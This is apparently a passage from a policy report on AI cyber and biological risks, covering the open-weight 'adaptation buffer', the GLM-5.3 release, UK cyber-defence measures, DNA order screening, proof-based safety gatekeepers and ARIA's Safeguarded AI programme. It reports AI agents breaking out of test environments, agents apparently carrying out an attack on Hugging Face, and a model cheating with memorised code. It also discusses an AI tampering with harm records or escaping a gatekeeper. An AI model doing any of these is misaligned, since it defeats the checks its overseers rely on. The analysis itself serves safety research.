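The number of attempts and the number of successes required also matter. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing a network attack in each run. Over ten runs, a rule that requires three successes would detect this model only 62% of the time, while one that requires a single success would detect it 97% of the time. The second rule would also raise an alarm 40% of the time for a model with only a 5% chance per run. That alarm rate is acceptable if the first response is limited to steps such as further tests and a warning to hospitals, and if officials restrict the model only after a firmer result.

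Finally, the safeguard has to exist when the warning comes. OpenAI could restrict Astra quickly because it controlled the servers. A government's response may depend on thousands of organisations installing an update, so the government needs to have set aside money, named an official who must decide by a deadline, and rehearsed the response.

### The adaptation buffer

Thresholds of this kind work much less well for open-weight models, because nobody can add a safeguard to copies that people have already downloaded. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes a different way to deal with these models in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She observes that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. Keeping a dangerous ability away from criminals permanently would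 therefore require increasingly intrusive controls that work less and less well.

The comparison with nuclear weapons supports her view. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that controlling their spread took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. AI has no such bottleneck once a model needs only a few chips.

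Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability first appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available. During this time, governments know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough estimate of the buffer's length.

| Models compared with the closed frontier | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
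| Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | AISI, cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, shorter cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, shorter cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | just under 7 months |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | Epoch, all abilities | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The AISI figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the others from Epoch AI and from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, are Chinese companies. On the simulated networks, V4-Pro did worse than a non-frontier model released seven months earlier, so AISI's summary of "4 to 7 months" somewhat understates V4-Pro's lag.

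These estimates could be wrong in either direction. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Some of the private testers may have run the open models on services that made them perform worse, which would exaggerate the difference between public and private results. AISI did not look for the best set-up for each open-weight model, so it may slightly overestimate how far they lag.

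The models that catch up are also cheaper. AISI estimated that a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

### GLM-5.3

The first real measurement of a buffer for a clearly dangerous ability came from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic limited to selected defenders in April. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. This delay lengthened the buffer, measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview, by about a tenth.

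Whether the buffer ended with that release depends on the test. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on its own. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the US testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The centre published that assessment on 17 September, so the halt in its publications that began in June evidently did not cover every model. In the closest comparison, from Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

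Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind. It lags by six to seven months on Epoch's cyber index, which places it at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that, in Irregular's separate tests on open-source code, about 80% of the successful runs examined drew on code the model had memorised, so GLM-5.3 may be weaker on software it has never seen. The buffer was probably about five months for writing exploits and seems to be longer for carrying out a whole attack on a company.

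Five months is less than half of the 12-month lead time in the previous section's example. Governments can start earlier if they have pre-deployment access, and a good forecast gives them even more notice. Toner also supports modest delays to open releases. But she doubts that a buffer would be enough if AI advanced very fast and several threats arrived together. She also does not propose it as a solution to AI systems that escape human control.

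### What defenders did with five months

Companies and open-source projects used Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 in critical software. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, compared with about 30 a month over the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes part of the increase to the developers' own improved methods for directing the models and filtering out false alarms.

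A fix protects only those who install it, and publishing one can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. This used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into working exploits. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 has since done the same with Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers therefore have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and organisations that wait months to update are now in more danger.

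It is harder to say how much harm this prevented. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This could be because the repairs worked, criminals are slow to adopt new tools, or victims can't tell which model an attacker used.

### Finding flaws in British government systems

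*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the broader aim of reducing the harm from an AI ability once it has spread to a given extent. The approach includes avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. For instance, a tested backup helps a hospital whether a criminal gang, an AI agent or a careless employee encrypted its records.

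Britain has published unusually specific results for one such defence. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly exercises in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search their public code for security flaws. One team had each AI agent challenge the previous one's conclusions, and a person then checked every line. Another ran ordinary security scanners, then had a model investigate the results. One of the most serious flaws let an outsider run code on a government machine by posting a comment on a public page.

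The teams made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. At that price, the exercise would be worthwhile even if AI made no further progress. Not all the findings were new or dangerous, and other safeguards already covered some of them. The government says it has repaired all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Officials therefore removed some weaknesses that attackers could have used, but the number of attacks they prevented can't be determined from these results.

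In October, Narayan, the AI minister, said that the time taken to fix identified weaknesses had fallen from 50 days to eight. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him crediting the government's central vulnerability-monitoring service, not the AI exercises. If officials identify ten weaknesses a day, the faster repairs would cut the number open at any moment from about 500 to about 80. That is a large reduction in exposure if the figure is right, but it comes from a speech and covers only weaknesses already found.

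Fixing known flaws faster may matter more than finding new ones. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 3 November that it had received 1,831 reports of cyber-attacks in a year, 80 of them nationally significant. It said most successful attacks still used known vulnerabilities, weak passwords and other credentials, or deception.

Basic precautions address all of these. The government's Cyber Essentials certificate requires organisations to update software promptly and control who can log in, among other things. The number of certificates rose by almost 20% in the past year. The government has reported that certified organisations make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate, so the certificate's own effect is probably smaller, but this is still some of the best evidence that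 a defence reduces losses.

### Incident plans and the cyber bill

The British government is also preparing for incidents in which AI agents act on their own. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned on 12 October that such an incident could spread faster and wider than the incidents governments usually plan for. The NCSC and AISI are working on how to respond.

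The attack on Hugging Face shows why incident response needs to be planned in advance. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A useful procedure would list whom the victim should call at each developer and cloud company, and specify who can order a shutdown. Britain's procedure was still unfinished in October, so nobody can yet say whether it will reduce harm.

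The government's legal plans are less definite than the minister's speech suggested. The government promised to "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for essential services such as hospitals and utilities. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the announcement gave regulators no new powers, set no timetable and placed no obligations on AI developers. She added that incident-reporting rules might apply only to the victims of incidents.

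Funding has since come faster than legislation. *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) lists £40 million in the October Budget for a National Agentic Security Unit, £70 million for an AI-powered centre to hunt for vulnerabilities, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a system that would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in public networks and critical infrastructure. It also reports that AISI's extra £120 million covers four years, or £30 million a year.

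The action plan meant to organise this work was due by the end of 2025. On 26 November 2026, unnamed sources told Martin that officials now aimed to publish it on 9 December. He does not expect anyone to enforce the cyber bill before 2028. If the length of the attacks an AI model can manage keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will be almost seven times as great by January 2028 as it was when he wrote.

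### Cyber-defence in other countries

The United States has tested whether software can also make the repairs. In August 2025, in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge run by the defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and patched 61%. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. These results are promising for repair, which British officials found was still a bottleneck, but the contest did not measure whether attacks declined.

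A much simpler American measure is a public list of security flaws that criminals are known to be exploiting, with deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. The security company Bitsight found in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one. Listed flaws would get more publicity even without the list, so the list does not explain the whole difference.

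The EU has put more of the burden on manufacturers. Since September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required them to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From December 2027, they must also supply security updates throughout a product's support period. It is too early to tell whether these rules reduce losses. Britain plans to consult next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches, which could lead it to put more of the burden on manufacturers too.

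### Biology

In biology, the closest equivalent to patching software is checking orders for synthetic DNA. Many companies that make DNA compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and verify the customer. A would-be attacker still needs the physical material, however good their AI model is.

The evidence for screening DNA orders comes from tests, since nobody has documented an attack that screening stopped. With the FBI's approval, Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the updated tools caught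 97% of the versions most likely to work. This was a good use of an adaptation buffer, though the fix helps only if suppliers use the updated tools.

Most governments have not required suppliers to screen. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. That year, the US told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to replace those rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

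Governments could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of biological AI models. In October 2026 AISI found that removing this knowledge from the training data of open-weight protein models worked, but that further training could bring the ability back. Screening by suppliers avoids this problem because altering a model doesn't change what they check. Its main weakness is that an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, which is a strong reason to make screening compulsory.

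## What would it mean to prove that an AI system stays within set limits?

DNA screening and software repairs reduce the harm an AI system can do, but they don't restrict what the system does. A government may want a guarantee that an AI system running a water network or a power grid cannot exceed certain limits. Tests alone can't provide that guarantee, so some researchers want to prove mathematically that the limits will hold.

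### How a proof differs from a test

A test samples cases, while a proof covers every case its assumptions allow. For example, a program that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, so a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. A proof can use the structure of addition instead. The program adds the binary digits one column at a time, from right to left. Each column contains two digits and a carry, so there are only eight possible combinations. If the program handles all eight correctly and passes on the right carry, it can add numbers of any length.

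Formal verification means writing a proof so precisely that a machine can check every step. The talk *Provably Safe AI*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an example involving a neural network trained to add. An automated tool turned the method the network had learned into a Python program. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that this program adds all numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. The proof covers the Python program, so it applies to the original network only if the two always give the same answers.

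### A world model, a specification and a verifier

An adding program only has to give the right answer, but an AI system that runs pumps has to have the right effect on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out a general framework for proving things about such effects. They point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

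Their framework has three parts, which we can illustrate with an AI system that controls the pumps filling a water tank:

- The world model is a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings. For the tank, it describes how fast water flows in at each pump setting and how much customers may use.
- The safety specification states precisely what must or must not happen, for example that the water never reaches level 10.
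- The verifier checks whether the AI system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

The guarantee can be absolute, or it can be an upper limit on the probability that the system breaks the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect relevant to safety, and to overestimate the range of possible effects where it can't be exact. They would also like society to decide collectively how much risk the specification allows.

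They rank verifiers from 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to 10, which produces a proof short enough for a person to read and check. A standard set of tests ranks at 2. In their view, strong guarantees start at 8, where the tester can at least calculate how much of the range of possible situations remains unchecked.

### The AI, its output or the whole system

"Provably safe AI" can refer to proofs about quite different things.

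| Subject of the proof | Example | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The AI itself | For every input, the network chooses a pump setting between 0% and 100% | Whether these settings keep the tank safe |
| One output | This pump schedule keeps the water below level 10 for the next hour | Whether the AI's next schedule will be safe |
| The whole system | The AI, pumps, valves and sensors together keep the water below level 10 | What happens if the world model is wrong, for example because it leaves out burst pipes |

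To prove something about the AI itself, researchers have to analyse the network. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large to analyse in this way. A proof about the AI's output avoids this problem. For example, if a language model translates a program into another programming language, a verifier can check that the two programs do the same thing even if nobody understands the model.

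Proving something about the whole system can also be easier than proving that each part works. Nobody can write a complete mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so nobody can prove that a self-driving car's vision is always correct. But engineers can define a collision, and may be able to prove that the car avoids one even if its vision sometimes fails.

### The gatekeeper and its backup

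In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI system's output takes effect only after the verifier approves it. ARIA's programme calls the component that enforces this a gatekeeper. People have to trust the gatekeeper, the world model and the specification, but they don't have to trust the AI, however complex it is.

Refusing an action is not always enough to keep people safe. If the gatekeeper switched off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway, the car could crash. The system therefore needs a backup controller that can bring it to a safe state, and engineers have to verify the backup as well. Verifying the backup is more practical than verifying the AI, because the backup only has to stop the car safely and so can be much simpler.

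The gatekeeper also has to act before it is too late for the backup to help. Suppose the water in the tank can rise by at most one level per step, and the backup closes a valve that takes two steps to shut. The water could rise two more levels in that time, so the backup has to take over at level 7 or lower to keep it below 10. The gatekeeper follows this procedure:

1. The AI proposes a pump setting, with a proof that the water will be at level 7 or lower after the next step.
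2. The gatekeeper checks the proof against the world model and the latest sensor reading.
3. If the proof is valid, the setting takes effect for one step. If it is invalid or missing, the backup takes over.

If the tank starts at level 7 or lower, every approved step leaves it at level 7 or lower. If the gatekeeper rejects a step, the water reaches level 9 at most before the valve closes. The specification therefore holds at every step, however badly the AI behaves. If the AI never produced a valid proof, the tank would remain safe, but the AI would be useless because the backup would always be in control.

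The guarantee depends on the world model and the sensor. If the sensor shows level 5 when the water is at level 9, the gatekeeper may accept a flawless proof and let the tank overflow. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor to compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to the backup when they differ. They also suggest approving actions for only a short time. If the world model has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With *ε* at 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

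The AI must also have no way around the gatekeeper. AI agents broke out of several test environments in 2026, so containment is a serious engineering problem in itself.

### How a certificate bounds a probability

Sometimes no controller can rule out the danger completely, because rainfall or demand is partly random. A proof can then establish an upper limit, or bound, on the probability of harm.

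Suppose that at each step the water in a tank rises by one level with probability 0.25 and falls by one with probability 0.75. It starts at level 2. The process stops if the tank is empty, and level 10 is unsafe. To bound the chance of ever reaching level 10, the engineers assign a number to each level *x*:

*V*(*x*) = 3^(*x* − 10)

This number is 1 at level 10 and a third as large at each level below. At the next step, it becomes three times as large with probability 0.25 and a third as large with probability 0.75. Its expected value, meaning its average over all the possibilities, is therefore:

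0.25 × 3*V* + 0.75 × *V*/3 = 0.75*V* + 0.25*V* = *V*

On average, then, the number does not change. It starts at *V*(2) = 1/6561, so its average at the end of the process is also 1/6561. *V* is then 1 if the water has reached level 10 and a tiny positive number if the tank is empty. If the probability of reaching level 10 were greater than 1/6561, those cases alone would push the average above 1/6561. The probability is therefore at most 1/6561, or about 0.015%.

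The function *V* is a certificate. Finding such a function can be hard, but anyone can check this one with a line of arithmetic. The bound is close to the exact probability, 1 in 7,381. To support the same bound with 95% confidence, engineers would need almost 20,000 test runs in which the water never reached level 10.

If the engineers have misjudged the inflow and the water really rises with probability 0.4, the real risk is about 2.2%, some 145 times the bound, even though the proof contains no error. *V* then grows by 40% on average at each step, so it is not a valid certificate for this tank.

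The engineers could choose a new function to suit the true probability. The table shows the resulting bounds and the bounds for a tank that fills slightly faster still.

| Chance of rising at each step | Certificate | Proven bound | Exact risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3^(*x* − 10) | 0.015% | 0.014% |
| 0.40 | 1.5^(*x* − 10) | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| 0.45 | 1.22^(*x* − 10) | 20% | 7.7% |

The certificate in the middle row is valid whenever the chance of rising is 0.4 or less. Engineers who are unsure of the exact chance but confident that it is no higher than 0.4 can therefore still prove a bound, though it is 256 times weaker than the one for 0.25.

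Tests are good at catching this kind of mistake. If the real risk is 2.2%, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of 200 runs will reach the unsafe level. If those runs are too dangerous to try, the engineers can count how often the water rises. In 100 steps, they would expect about 25 rises if their model were right and about 40 if the true chance were 0.4. Engineers therefore still need tests when they have a proof, but they can focus them on whether the world model is accurate.

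### Neural certificates

A certificate is easy to find for a tank described by a single number. It is harder to find for a robot, whose state may involve dozens of numbers, including the position and speed of each joint, and whose controller may be a neural network. Researchers have therefore started to train a second neural network to propose the certificate.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the usual method as a loop. A learner trains the network on a limited sample of states until it seems to meet the conditions for a certificate. A verifier then searches all the states in the model for one where a condition fails. If the verifier finds such a counterexample, the learner adds it to the sample and retrains the network. The loop ends when the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, or when time runs out.

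People have to trust the verifier, but not the network that proposed the certificate, because the verifier will reject a wrong proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program of a few hundred lines can check an ordinary formal proof, so experts can realistically inspect the program thoroughly. Checking a neural certificate is more complicated, because the program has to cover infinitely many states and allow for the computer's rounding errors.

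*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) shows one way to do this for controllers that must reach a target without entering an unsafe area, despite random disturbances. The certificate must be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − *p*) in the unsafe area, where *p* is the guaranteed probability of success. For a 99% guarantee, it must be at least 100 in the unsafe area. It must also fall on average at every step until the system reaches the target. The reasoning is the same as for the tank, whose certificate is 6,561 times larger at the unsafe level than at the start.

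Their verifier covers the possible states with a grid and checks the fall at each grid point. It requires a slightly larger fall than necessary, to allow for the states between the points. This works because the researchers can calculate how quickly the functions involved can change between states.

| Task | Success probability guaranteed by the new method | Guaranteed by a simpler method |
|---|---|---|
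| Steering a simple two-dimensional system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Balancing a pendulum upright | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Avoiding two obstacles | 90.4% | None |

Žikelić and colleagues also started with poorly trained controllers and used the loop to improve each controller together with its certificate. This produced verified controllers for two of the tasks but not for the pendulum.

These figures are lower limits, so the controllers may do better than the table shows. But a 90.4% guarantee allows almost one failure in ten, which is far too many for a power station. The tasks are also tiny, and the guarantees depend on the researchers having described the system and its random disturbances correctly, as in the tank example.

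*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the method to systems that change continuously instead of in steps, such as a pendulum balanced by a neural network. Abate also describes an attempt to verify larger systems by replacing the exhaustive check with a statistical guarantee based on samples. This is more practical, but the result is closer to a very well-analysed test than to a proof.

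### When nobody knows which world model is right

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) address the weakness of proofs that rely on a single world model. They imagine a committee whose members have different theories about the world, all equally consistent with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the risk, the result may be lower than the right member's estimate. Using the highest estimate ensures that the committee doesn't underestimate the risk.

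Some theories fit the evidence better than others, so Bengio and colleagues give each theory a probability and update it as new data arrive. They then ignore theories that have become too improbable and use the highest risk under any remaining theory.

In the tank example, suppose the engineers give a 90% probability to the model in which the chance of rising is 0.25 and 10% to the one in which it is 0.4. The weighted average of the two risks is 0.23%, while the more cautious figure is 2.2%. If the company tolerates a risk of 1%, the tank could operate under the averaging rule but not under the cautious one. If the engineers then saw 40 rises in 100 steps, the probability of the more dangerous model would increase from 10% to about 96%.

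At any time, the method keeps a list of every theory whose probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. Let *P* be the true theory's starting probability and *δ* the chance of error the user will accept. If *α* is less than *δ* × *P*, the method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, that the true theory always stays on the list. The highest risk given by any theory on the list is then never lower than the true risk.

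Bengio and colleagues tried this in a simulated game where an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options. The agent seeks high rewards, but a reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion and ends the game. A guardrail blocks any option whose estimated risk is too high. With *α* close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With *α* close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the risks.

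The game started with 1,024 equally probable theories. Being 95% sure of keeping the true one would require *α* to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The guarantee therefore requires a setting close to zero, where the guardrail was least useful. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution among the problems they have not solved.

The method also fails if the true theory is not on the list. If the tank really rises with probability 0.45 and the engineers considered only 0.25 and 0.4, the risk is 7.7% and the cautious estimate is still 2.2%. It could also fail if an AI system interferes with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, a theory about harm and a theory about recorded harm fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting interference as a harm, so that the guardrail is meant to prevent the first attempt.

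### Can anyone model people and living things?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), the most detailed critique of these ideas, argues that a proof applies to symbols and that the world is not made of symbols. For example, engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the code would run as designed, not that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

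Dickson expects biology to be much harder. To prove that a new DNA sequence can't harm people, researchers would have to predict how it affects the human body. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple cell for 20 minutes, which was about the limit of what was possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. Hatfield-Dodds thinks a proof of this kind would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

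A reader replied to Dickson that researchers had proposed something narrower, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This requires a list of forbidden sequences and a reliable way to compare orders with it, both of which are realistic. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI system that would check any sequence against a limit on its risk of harmful use, and Dickson's criticism applies to that system. Even for the synthesiser, a proof that it follows its list offers no protection against dangerous sequences missing from the list, such as those for the AI-redesigned proteins that Wittmann and colleagues tested.

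Steve Omohundro, who has written about provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, gave another answer in the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers' models build on it. Another participant objected that nobody can work out from that theory how water freezes without relying on experiments. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that determining whether a molecule is toxic requires knowledge of human cells as well as physics. Omohundro's answer is therefore much more convincing for circuits and pipes than for human bodies.

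Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. If a pedestrian can run at up to 3 metres per second, two seconds later they must be within 6 metres of where they were. A car that stays outside that circle can't hit them, whatever they do. This works well for physical movement but poorly for conversation, because nobody can set a similar limit on what people might do after reading a chatbot's answer. If the model allowed for every possible reaction, the gatekeeper would have to block almost every answer.

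Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately. This is a weak argument, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. Their stronger argument is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds replies that "you've just moved it around a bit", and would rather study the likely dangers directly. Stating the assumption is clearly useful for the tank, because engineers can measure how often the water rises, but it is less useful when nobody knows how to check the assumption.

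The advocates' definition explicitly allows an upper limit on the probability of failure, so Dickson is also wrong to suggest that they mostly promise a failure rate of zero. His main objection still applies, though, because such a limit is only as good as the world model behind it.

### What the specification leaves out

Even if a proof is correct and the world model is accurate, the specification can miss something important. An AI system could follow the rule that the tank must never reach level 10 by keeping the tank empty, which would leave a hospital without water. Engineers would quickly notice this and add a minimum level, but listing everything that matters is hard when an AI system can do many different things.

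One participant in the discussion of Dickson's post gave an example from software. Suppose a program sends ordinary requests to someone else's database, and together they trigger an unknown fault. It may be possible to prove that the program does what its owner wants, but proving that it never damages other systems would require describing every way those systems could fail. Defining a word like "harm" for a general-purpose assistant is even harder.

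Dalrymple and colleagues propose several partial solutions. Developers can use several specifications at once, or deliberately strict ones that also forbid some harmless actions. AI systems can look for cases where two proposed specifications conflict, so that people can decide which is right. Regulators and the public can also read a specification and object to it, which they can't do with a neural network's weights. Aviation authorities already assess safety requirements in this way, but the public largely agrees on what counts as a failure for aircraft.

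Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, thinks that some of these limits are fundamental and that better engineering will not remove them. Young reports a proof that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, which means that no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time as the cases get larger. However, the result concerns all possible cases, and engineers can choose easier ones. Omohundro likewise says of software in general that nobody can verify every possible program, but programmers can write programs that are possible to verify. This helps with finding proofs, but programmers still have to decide what to prove.

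Dickson accepts that AI will probably make proofs easier to find, but doubts that it will help much in time with modelling the world and specifying what people want. Dalrymple and colleagues are more optimistic because AI can also suggest models and specifications. People would still have to check those suggestions, and an error in one would undermine every proof that relied on it.

### A proof about the wrong object

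A government might receive a valid proof about a machine that differs from the one it has bought. Dickson points out that the buyer of a DNA synthesiser can't easily tell whether its circuits match those in the proof or whether somebody has added a back door. A chatbot user can check even less, because the model runs on a company's servers and the company can replace it at any time. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need intensive and continuous inspections alongside them.

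In 2024 he thought AI companies were unlikely to agree to this. OpenAI has since promised outside evaluators access to source code and monitoring systems, so he may have been too pessimistic about part of it. But nobody has announced an inspection that would connect a proof to the particular chips running a model.

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposed remedy starts with the hardware. Engineers would first verify simple components, such as sensors and memory chips, and build them so that they reveal any tampering. They would then combine these components into larger systems and prove that each combination is safe if its parts are. The hardware needs this protection because attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting its physical properties. Providing it would be expensive, because companies would have to replace much of their current equipment.

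Even then, the proof would cover only systems built this way. One participant told Omohundro that an AI system seeking power could set up its own equipment elsewhere, where no gatekeeper would check its actions. Omohundro agreed that this problem was "potentially huge". His long-term designs require every AI system to run on a single proven infrastructure, which no government could bring about alone.

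## What did the UK's Safeguarded AI programme set out to build, and why did it change course?

In 2024 ARIA, the British research agency, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to build a proof-checking gatekeeper and show it working in an industry where failures are dangerous. By May 2026 ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning part and the second round of industrial projects. The programme now focuses on tools for writing proofs and on proving that important software can resist attack.

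### The plan of 2024

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, published his plan in February 2024 and later revised it in response to comments. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) divided the work into three technical areas, each answering a common objection.

| Area | Objection | Planned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can state formally what safety means in the real world | Software in which experts without mathematical training can model their own systems, and a checker for proofs |
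| Machine learning | AI that provably meets such a statement could not compete economically | A controller, tested in simulation, that has proven safety limits and outperforms controllers without them |
| Applications | Companies would use ordinary AI anyway | An organisation that uses a safeguarded system in its real operations |

Under this plan, frontier models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and would search for proofs. Developers would also retrain a frontier model until it became a controller that could be verified with a proof.

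Dalrymple wanted AI to be controlling or advising on at least one critical system, such as an electricity grid or a supply chain, by the end of the programme. The AI had to be more effective and more robust than existing operations, and the field had to be one where full use would be worth billions of pounds. He expected ARIA's research to open up new options for safety and governance in 3 to 10 years, whereas AISI's work would inform policy directly.

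### From a demonstration to an agreement

Dalrymple also wanted the countries and companies competing over AI to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until the world had adequate defences against AI that escapes human control. He used game theory to work out when they might accept such a deal.

Whether people choose the safer route depends on how long they expect it to take and how much money they expect it to make along the way. Dalrymple assumed that in 2024 people expected it to take 30 years and yield 3% of the profit from unconstrained AI, which gave them no reason to choose it. He thought an agreement would become possible if they expected it to take less than 15 years and yield more than 5%. A successful programme would change their expectations to 13 years and 6%, and he hoped the reality would be 10 years and 20%.

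Within those limits, the competitors would be in what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. If each trusts the other to go after the stag, neither gains by leaving, but a hunter who expects to be abandoned should settle for a hare. So even in Dalrymple's model, a successful demonstration would make an agreement possible but not certain. The numbers are his assumptions, and the expected 6% is close enough to the 5% limit that a small error could change the result.

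### Why ARIA stopped an £18 million competition

ARIA intended the machine-learning money for a single UK non-profit with strict security, which would keep much of its research confidential. ARIA (2025) offered a total of £1 million in its call for applications for up to five teams to prepare proposals, and then a single grant of £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget. The deadline for the large grant was 1 October 2025.

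Nobody received it. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He was therefore responding to a trend across four or five models.

Dalrymple now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the abilities he had meant to fund, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. He told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably select none of the applicants. The chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and ARIA's chief executive agreed. Dalrymple recalled that this happened just before applications were due to close, which would put the decision around September if ARIA kept to its timetable.

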